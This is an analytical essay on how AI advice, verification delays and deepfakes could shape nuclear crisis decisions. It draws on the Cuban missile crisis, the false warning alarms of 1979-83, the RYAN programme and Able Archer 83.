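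Jensen and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that decision-support tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could gradually make such threats seem more normal to their users. The evidence for this is thin, since the study did not test how the answers affected human readers. Still, Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed that people readily adopt a chatbot's answers, and Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to rely on AI advice may carry it out with little thought.

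Simulations can also influence policy before any crisis begins. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, had GPT-5.1 run a nuclear scenario 100 times, varying assumptions such as the unity of alliances and leaders' willingness to take risks. Comparing the runs can show how these assumptions affect the outcome, but it cannot reveal a mistake in how the model simulates leaders' behavior, because every run would repeat it.

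## How AI changes the time available to decide and to check

Officials who doubt a report, or a model's advice about it, can wait and check, but only until a deadline set by events, such as the arrival of a ship or the impact of a missile. Before then, they need time to analyse raw reports and reach a judgement, and time to verify that judgement. AI can shorten the analysis, but its mistakes and the forgeries it makes possible can lengthen the verification.

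A government might have 12 hours to decide what to do about a ship before it reaches port. Its analysts need eight hours to go through the reports and three to check their conclusion, so they finish with an hour to spare. A language model could cut the analysis to one hour. If checking still takes three hours, the government gains seven hours. But if some of the reports may be forged, and the model's summary doesn't show where its claims came from, checking might take 12 hours. The work would then take 13 hours in total, and the government would miss the deadline.

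AI can speed up some checks too, such as searching an archive for earlier copies of a picture. But officials often have to wait for a satellite to pass over or a foreign minister to call back, and AI doesn't make either happen sooner.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *A* the harm from acting against a threat that does not exist, and *I* the harm from failing to act against a real one. The average harm is (1 − *p*)*A* from acting and *pI* from not acting. A leader who must decide at once should therefore act only if *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *I*).

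In this example, a threat is 70 per cent likely to be real, wrongful action causes a loss of 100 and wrongful inaction causes a loss of 50. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 50 = 35. The leader should act, but only by a small margin, since acting is the better choice only when the threat is more than 67 per cent likely to be real.

A perfect check would remove all of the expected loss of 30, so it is worth any delay that causes a smaller loss. Most checks are imperfect. One might pass every true report but catch only half of the false ones. Of 100 reports like this one, 70 are true and 30 are false, so the leader would act on the 70 true reports and 15 false ones. Catching the other 15 false reports cuts the average loss from 30 to 15 per report, so the check is worth 15.

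Forgeries reduce this value because their makers design them to pass checks. If the check catches only a tenth of the false reports, 27 of the 30 get through and the check is worth 3. The table also shows how long the leader should be willing to wait if each hour of delay means a loss of 5.

| False reports the check catches | Value of the check | Longest wait worth accepting | Chance that a report is true if it passes |
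|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 6 hours | 100% |
| Half | 15 | 3 hours | 82% |
| One in ten | 3 | 36 minutes | 72% |

Officials may not know that a check has become less effective. If they think it still catches half of the false reports, they may wait three hours for it, losing 15 from the delay to gain 3 from the check. They will also be too confident in the reports that pass.

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. If the threat were 50 per cent likely, the leader's best choice would be to do nothing, with an expected loss of 25. A report that passed the half-effective check would then be 67 per cent likely to be true. That is the threshold for acting, so acting on the report would be no better than ignoring it. The check would therefore be worth nothing, while a perfect one would be worth 25.

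Leaders can sometimes take a reversible step that does little harm while they wait. If a precaution causes a loss of 5 when the threat is false and prevents the full loss of 50 when it is real, it makes sense whenever the probability that the threat is real is above about 9 per cent (5 ÷ 55).

No leader knows these probabilities and harms precisely, and the harm from delay seldom grows steadily. It may stay close to zero for days and then become enormous within a minute.

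### What time bought in the Cuban missile crisis

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. The photographs left little doubt that the missiles were there, so by the rule above there was little to gain from checking again. The extra days gave Kennedy's advisers time to find better options and think harder about the consequences of each.

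On the first day, Kennedy and his advisers talked mostly about air strikes, and Kennedy expected at least to destroy the missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a broader attack. According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Chiefs agreed that they would rather do nothing than strike only the medium-range missiles. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, set out three courses of action, one of which included a naval blockade.

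The advice did not move steadily towards caution. By 18 October new photographs had revealed sites for longer-range missiles, and McNamara thought this called for faster and more decisive action. But documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) show that his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, was making notes that day on a possible final settlement in which the United States would give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. On 19 October Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", according to the History News Network.

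The air strike also looked less decisive once the military had planned it in detail. McNamara told Kennedy on 21 October that an invasion could follow within seven days of the first air attack, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). At the same meeting General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade the next day, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said he would probably not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours.

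Time did not change everyone's mind. On 27 October, hours before the settlement, the Joint Chiefs were still proposing air strikes and an invasion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

Even with time to check, American officials did not learn everything that mattered. On 20 October the CIA estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, Klein writes on History.com. The Soviets also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads on the island, 80 of them for cruise missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Some of the cruise missiles were 15 miles from the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Photo analysts spotted a launcher for another type of short-range nuclear missile on 25 October, but American policymakers did not learn until 1992 that its warheads had been in Cuba too. *The Cuban Missile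 Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) reports that US intelligence also missed nuclear torpedoes. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the tactical weapons were still in Cuba when the blockade ended on 20 November.

Military planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion even if nobody used nuclear weapons. The blockade was therefore a better choice than Kennedy's advisers could have known. They were underestimating *A* in the rule, and choosing a step they could reverse protected them from that mistake.

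Faster analysis would have made little difference in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, so analysts had no new U-2 photographs of the area for more than five weeks. Once new photographs arrived, analysts identified the missiles in about a day, and the president's advisers then debated what to do for most of a week. They had that long largely because the government kept the discovery secret. Today a commercial satellite company, or an amateur with image-recognition software, might publish the pictures first. AI might then shorten a president's private discussions by several days while saving analysts a few hours.

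### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

A missile attack leaves far less time. By the 1970s American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but one radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of those launched from submarines near the coast. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He later recalled wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, not a missile.

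The next alarm, on 9 November, looked much worse. Software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and staff could not immediately tell that they were imaginary. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the display did not match the satellite and radar data they received directly. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning false in under six minutes.

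Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he was also much closer to the events than Kimball.

The officers rejected the warning without knowing what had caused it. Investigators then spent four months looking for the cause, according to NORAD (1980), and its commander acknowledged that they could not reproduce the exact failure. This is encouraging for anyone who has to judge an AI system's output, because officials can reject a model's report of an attack if independent sensors show that none is under way, even if nobody can explain in time why the model reported it.

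The most fully documented false alarm was at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two missiles approaching from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller also ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. Over the next quarter of an hour, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while one at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles from submarines and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

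All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The senators found that they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the error. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

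Ending the alert took 33 minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on nuclear forces, reconstructed the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but nine minutes later an officer at the Pentagon moved the discussion to a more senior conference. The senators thought he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The move triggered further procedures, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the main conference had ended.

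Hart and Goldwater called the order to the bomber crews prudent, and the rule for precautions that do little harm supports them, at least for the first night. Podvig finds the second alert harder to defend, because by then everybody knew that the system was producing errors. He sees no good reason for either incident to have lasted so long, since people had the right information but kept following their checklists.

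Two of the three clues in June 1980 depended on the false data being nonsense. A language model's false report would probably describe a logical sequence of events, and if every command post received the same report, there would be no discrepancies to notice. Officers could then check the report only against the sensors. Podvig also asks readers to imagine officers looking at an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have established whether the assessment was correct if NORAD did not know how the software had produced it.

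The two senators also worried about the opposite mistake. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack if an adversary had first fed false data into the system. The crews might have spent the few minutes they had looking for another faulty chip.

Some of the remedies were simple. NORAD had never been able to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it installed a display for this. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

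A false warning of a Soviet attack may have come close to reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report the attack, then rang again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its date is disputed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places it on 9 November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the calls.

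### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense, and Soviet leaders were worried about a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was genuine, and he reported a malfunction.

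Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. RFE/RL reports that he also distrusted the recently installed satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert was suspiciously clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. He put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and felt relieved only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed.

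The radars' failure to detect missiles was weaker evidence against an attack than it sounds. They could detect warheads only above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, but for most of the added time the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack, so they could not be used to check the satellites' reports. An AI system that gives an early warning from faint signs could create the same problem, because stronger evidence would not yet be available.

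Forden and colleagues think the satellite probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of missile engines. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that one reflection could not cause a false alarm in both.

Petrov was not the only safeguard against a nuclear war. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that a decision to use nuclear weapons would have required confirmation from several systems. But nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

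When a Soviet warning system reported five incoming US missiles in 1983, Stanislav Petrov's best argument that the alarm was false was that five were too few for a real attack. This argument worked because the warning was an accident, whereas someone forging a warning would choose a believable number of missiles.

### Experts with an AI adviser

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gathered experts on technology and the region to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it was making its recommendations, and they wanted to compare these with the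 views of the people in the room. They had to judge the assistant's reliability in addition to that of their other advisers.

The scenario also included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect such a video to slow leaders down while they work out whether it is genuine. But public anger could push them to act before they have finished checking.

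The exercise was a discussion of an imaginary assistant, not an experiment. It had no comparison group without an assistant, and the article does not report how long anything took. The system was also unfamiliar to the participants, and officials used to a reliable one might ask far fewer questions. One participant compared having the assistant in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group with too much confidence in an AI could simply converge on its view.

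Training could help officials answer some of their questions about an AI system before a crisis. If they already know what the system does well and where it fails, they can spend the time they have on the particular recommendation.

### Does AI speed decisions up or buy time?

Many specialists expect AI to leave leaders with less time. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that it could speed up operations until leaders feel they must authorise a response before they understand the situation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* gives a similar warning and adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative ones. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, describes a real war in which AI-driven systems shortened decision cycles and one mission took just over ten minutes.

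Others expect AI to give leaders more time, or at least to help them use it better. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will matter most by helping people think about escalation and bargaining under extreme uncertainty. Chivvis and Kavanagh also see a benefit in an assistant that slows a meeting down by making leaders consider options they had missed.

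The two sides disagree partly because optimists mostly have in mind the time analysis takes, which AI clearly shortens, while pessimists are thinking of the deadline for deciding. An adversary who uses AI to plan and strike sooner leaves the other side less time, even though AI cannot make a ballistic missile fly faster. Leaders who fear such an adversary may also act early, even if the fear is mistaken.

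How much AI matters also depends on how long the crisis lasts. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes if they intend to launch missiles before an enemy's arrive, but days or weeks in other crises. When there are only minutes, AI can save little time on analysis, because computers were already processing warning data automatically in 1979. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, such as the one over Cuba, leaders spend much of the time arguing about what to do. AI could make the biggest difference when the deadline is a few hours or days away, because reading and summarising reports can take up most of that time.

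There is good evidence that AI speeds up decisions about strikes in a war that has already begun, but much less about whether it speeds up a leader's decision to start or escalate one. Akita's ten-minute mission shows how fast forces can carry out an attack, but not how long anyone spent deciding whether to make it.

Whether AI gives officials more time to decide depends on how they use the hours it saves. They could use them for checking, but they could also use them to handle more targets or act sooner. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy encourages these other uses by treating slowness as a greater danger than imperfect AI. Officials caught the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship only after aircraft had taken off, though they could presumably have made the same check before takeoff.

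## How two adversaries can mislead each other

When a government acts on a false report, its adversary usually sees the action but not the mistake behind it. If Chinese officials noticed American aircraft taking off to intercept the ship, they had to guess the reason for the flights without knowing about the chatbot. Their guess could easily have been more alarming than the truth. Two governments that keep guessing at each other's motives this way can end up in inadvertent escalation, in which actions worsen a conflict without being meant to.

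### A loop, step by step

Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute, and each puts the chance that the other is preparing to attack at 10 per cent. B moves some missiles out of their base so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. A's AI system treats such a move as three times as likely before an attack as at other times. It multiplies the odds of an attack by three, from 1:9 to 1:3, raising the probability to 25 per cent. A puts its air force on alert as a precaution. B's system works the same way, and the two governments go on responding to each other.

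| What happens | A's estimate that B will attack | B's estimate that A will attack |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute begins | 10% | 10% |
| B moves its missiles out of their base | 25% | 10% |
| A puts its air force on alert | 25% | 25% |
| B readies its bombers | 50% | 25% |
| A readies its own missiles | 50% | 50% |
| B moves troops to the border | 75% | 50% |

Neither country has planned an attack. The first update may be reasonable, but A's system makes a mistake when it updates again after B readies its bombers. A frightened B would respond to A's alert in much the same way as an aggressive B. If both were equally likely to ready their bombers, the move would not be evidence of B's intentions, and A's estimate should stay at 25 per cent. In effect, A is treating a reaction to its own alert as new evidence about B, which is circular reporting that passes through an adversary.

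Governments fell into this trap long before AI. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. AI could speed up each step and attach a precise number to it. Software could also correct the mistake, but only if it had information about its own side's actions, which military secrecy often keeps from analysts. The closest historical parallel to the loop above is the war scare of the 1980s. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, describes how many American officials could not match their own forces' secret operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to them.

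### RYAN and its computer

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They ran the effort through a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A CIA historical study (1997) concluded that the Soviet fear was probably genuine, though some Western observers dismissed the alert as a propaganda trick.

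Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. Many of their senior commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and the United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. But the missiles could not have reached Moscow from West Germany, because their range was 1,800 kilometres, not the 2,500 that Soviet-bloc sources believed.

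The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a computer model that the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, began using in 1979. It used 40,000 weighted data points to compare the military, economic and political strength of the two superpowers. American strength was set at 100, and the KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, was receiving the results monthly.

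The model's weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. This led them to read a score of relative strength as a measure of danger. A slump in the Soviet economy would have brought the score closer to the warning threshold even if the United States had not changed its plans. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had tied its war plans to the model, but it suspected that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

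### How the instructions shaped the reports

RYAN also relied on intelligence officers abroad, who had to watch for a long list of warning signs. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a translated catalogue of these signs from November 1984. Examples in the historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) include unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their collections to safety. The programme did not settle the final list of 292 items until 1986.

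A list this long produces warnings even in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons, an honest and thorough officer would find about 15 of them a fortnight on average. Headquarters could interpret that number only if it knew how many signs usually appeared, but under the instructions officers were to report signs of war, not to record how many appeared in ordinary fortnights.

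In early 1984, an officer at the KGB's London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had got the story from a British newspaper but, as was usual in KGB reporting, did not name its source. Another officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow singled out that report as especially interesting.

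Most of the London officers had become sceptical of RYAN by then, but they forwarded whatever matched the list. Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the station while secretly spying for Britain, later said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further.

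A language model with the same instructions could be worse in one respect. The London officers often failed to send their compulsory fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to remind them. Software would not skip reports out of boredom or skepticism about the exercise. It would report every blood drive it found in Britain, in serious, well-written prose.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, the Western military alliance NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. That year's exercise added new procedures for releasing the weapons and a simulated rise through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare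 Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the wider series of exercises that autumn included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, and that air units suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise.

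Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw evidence of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level. This is the point at which A could have stopped the loop in the example above. The board concluded that officers in Europe had acted correctly but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what the changes in Soviet behaviour might mean. In 1989, Perroots asked what might have happened if NATO had begun "a precautionary generation of forces", meaning readied its own weapons. According to the National Security Archive, two senior CIA officials conceded in reply that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences.

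### How near was war?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the United States might have unintentionally placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board objected partly to the method, and wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour a rough probability and describe the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Even if Soviet fear had been the least likely explanation, ignoring it would have been the most dangerous mistake, because the United States might have kept holding exercises that looked like preparations for war.

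Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. In his account, RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". In August 1984 the Stasi was still holding talks with KGB experts about a new system for detecting preparations for an attack (Stasi 1984). The Soviet leadership would have been very unlikely to start a nuclear war based on the output of an unfinished computer program.

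Warsaw Pact governments, the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, also knew a good deal about the Able Archer exercise. An East German briefing written beforehand described the scenario and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo did not discuss the exercise at its next two meetings, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to his attention.

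This dispute depends heavily on when the Soviet alert ended. Miles dates the end to 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, and points out that nobody who feared a disguised attack would have relaxed then. The board reported that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by 11 November, which would greatly weaken his argument. Large parts of the board's evidence on Soviet forces remain secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

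Both accounts have thin sources. The story of a near-war began with Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that no researcher has found. Jones and colleagues, who believe the danger was real, think the board's new details about RYAN and its computer probably came from him too. As with Curveball, several apparently separate reports may go back to one man. Miles uses Eastern European archives and interviews with Soviet officers, but the KGB's own archives are mostly closed, and officers have reasons to deny that they nearly started a nuclear war by mistake. There is also some contrary evidence from the Soviet military. In a February 1984 analysis published by the National Security Archive, the General Staff complained that NATO's exercises were hard to distinguish from real preparations for large-scale aggression.

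Miles is more convincing about the leadership, since there is no good evidence that the Politburo considered striking first. The board is more convincing about the air forces in Germany and Poland, which did take unusual precautions with nuclear weapons, whatever their leaders believed. The risk depended less on Moscow's plans than on how Soviet officers would have reacted if NATO had matched their alert, which nobody can know. RYAN probably did not cause the alert. The blood donors and newspaper stories date from the following spring, so they show how a warning system's own instructions can generate its warnings, but not that RYAN nearly started a war in November.

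### Synthetic foresight

According to a theory published in 2026, generative AI could make loops like these more likely. Military planners distinguish between forecasting, which means estimating how likely an event is, and foresight, which means imagining unlikely events to prepare for them. Generative AI can blur the two by giving a leader a detailed simulation of an attack with a probability attached. In the theory, this is called "synthetic foresight" and could make a nuclear crisis worse in three ways.

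Extreme scenarios can become familiar through repetition. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American ships near Taiwan, planners who once thought this far-fetched may start to treat it as a normal possibility and include it in their plans.

Ambiguous acts can also look hostile. In 2025, Iran retaliated for American air strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression. Finally, predicting an attack can provoke one, because a government that prepares for it gives its adversary a reason to prepare too.

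The evidence for this is argument and two fictional crises, which ChatGPT and other language models helped to write. In one, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa in the next four days. American forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent. In the other, India and Pakistan go through much the same sequence after a bombing in Kashmir.

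These stories make the mechanism easy to picture, but the writer decides how the officers behave. In the first, the admiral overrules colleagues who suggest that China may only be holding an exercise, but a real admiral might listen to them. The models that helped write the stories may also have introduced their own bias toward escalation, which would make the stories a poor test of how human crises unfold.

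The three mechanisms are not equally plausible. History supports the idea that forecasts can provoke a reaction, since governments have long alarmed each other with precautions. There is much less evidence that repeated simulations make planners more willing to accept nuclear war, even though models readily recommend nuclear threats in some simulated crises. Nobody has reported that an AI system misread Iran's attack on the base in Qatar. A current language model with access to the day's news would probably have detected that Iran was trying not to kill anyone, but a narrower system that had only missile-tracking data could not have done so. Under the same theory, AI could encourage restraint if governments design and use it for that purpose.

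### When the truth sounds like a trick

A government that realises it has frightened its adversary can try to reassure it with a public statement, a private message, a photograph or a call on a hotline. This works only if the adversary believes the reassurance. People who know about fakes will doubt genuine evidence, which gives liars an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, in their work on deepfakes, called the "liar's dividend". In a crisis, the same doubt harms honest governments, because their adversaries can dismiss genuine reassurances, warnings and photographs as fake.

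Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A has sent its missiles back to base or is still preparing to attack. A then sends photographs of the missiles in their sheds. If A would send such photographs 90 per cent of the time when the missiles were back, and could produce convincing forgeries only 5 per cent of the time when they were not, the photographs make it 95 per cent likely that the missiles are back. If better tools raise the chance of a convincing forgery to 45 per cent, the same photographs make it only 67 per cent likely. Even genuine photographs lose most of their value as evidence, because A could more easily have faked them.

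AI makes less difference to statements about intentions, because a president who promises not to attack could always have been lying. It mainly makes it harder to know whether the president spoke at all. During the war between Russia and Ukraine, deepfakes have shown Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender and Vladimir Putin declaring martial law. Uttryck Magazine's *Fake News, Real Missiles* claims that some Russians followed the evacuation orders in the Putin video, but gives no source. If either president really ordered his troops to stop fighting, soldiers on both sides would have a reason to wait for confirmation.

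Experiments on ordinary citizens suggest that the liar's dividend is real but limited. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of scandals involving politicians. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation gained support, but the same excuse did not work against a video. Video was harder to fake a few years ago than it is now, so the excuse may come to work against video too. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot fakes, but made them more likely to think that genuine videos were fake.

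It is unclear how far these results apply to state leaders. The participants were judging politicians in their own country and lost nothing if they were wrong. Heads of government have analysts and satellites to help them check claims, which the participants did not, so the effect should be smaller for leaders. But leaders expect foreign rivals to deceive them, so they may more readily disbelieve something true.

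Long before AI, diplomats could exploit the existence of fakes to dismiss genuine evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. At the United Nations in October 1962, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, displayed genuine photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, dismissed them as false. He could also point out that Stevenson had shown a General Assembly committee a misleading photograph in April 1961, when the United States was trying to hide its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion. Stevenson had not known that the photograph was misleading, but it still damaged his credibility when he presented the genuine ones.

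The clearest recent case began on 2 September 2025, when President Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated, citing an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. Initial checks by Reuters found no sign of manipulation. There is no evidence that Ñáñez's claim changed either government's decisions, and it may have been meant mainly for the public.

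Both denials were probably meant for audiences with fewer ways to check them. The Soviet government knew where its missiles were, and Venezuela could find out whether a boat and its crew had disappeared. The liar's dividend may therefore do the most harm among allies and neutral governments, which often have to decide whom to support without satellites or witnesses of their own.

A reputation for lying can have the same effect even when nothing has been faked. In 1983 and 1984, at least some Soviet officers were frightened, but the Soviet Union was also running a noisy propaganda campaign against the new American missiles. American analysts took expressions of fear to be part of that campaign. According to a 1988 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, recalled that President Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid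 or pretending to be afraid, and that the United States should ignore them in either case. But a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking.

Britain tried to pass on the warning, but Washington discounted that too. Jones and colleagues report that some American officials suspected the British Foreign Office of using the war scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. The suspicion was reasonable, since Britain could have had such a motive, but the warning could still be true even if it served British interests.

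Actions that require a government to give something up are more believable than pictures or promises. A government that moves its bombers away from the border in view of the other side's satellites becomes less ready for war, which an aggressor would be reluctant to do. Deepfakes are less of a problem for such signals because the adversary collects the evidence itself. But these signals are slow, and a leader who fears an attack may be unwilling to move the bombers first.

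### What each side would need to know

To interpret an alert correctly, a government needs to know something about how its adversary decided on it. If an AI system recommended the alert, it would help to know what the system counts as a warning sign, whether it accounts for its own side's moves, and whether anyone checks its conclusions before forces move. B might react more calmly if it knew that A's software recommends an alert whenever missiles leave their base, and less calmly if it knew that A's officers had only two minutes to object.

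Governments have good reasons to keep the workings of their warning systems secret. An adversary that knew which signs triggered a warning could avoid them before a real attack. It could also produce them deliberately, to wear out the people watching or to make the government reveal its plans. Disclosing what a system cannot detect would be worse, and even a seemingly harmless description of the data might expose an agent or an intercepted line of communication. If Moscow had published its list of RYAN indicators in 1983, NATO could have left the dummy warheads in their hangars to avoid alarming Moscow, but it would also have learned what to hide if it ever planned an attack.

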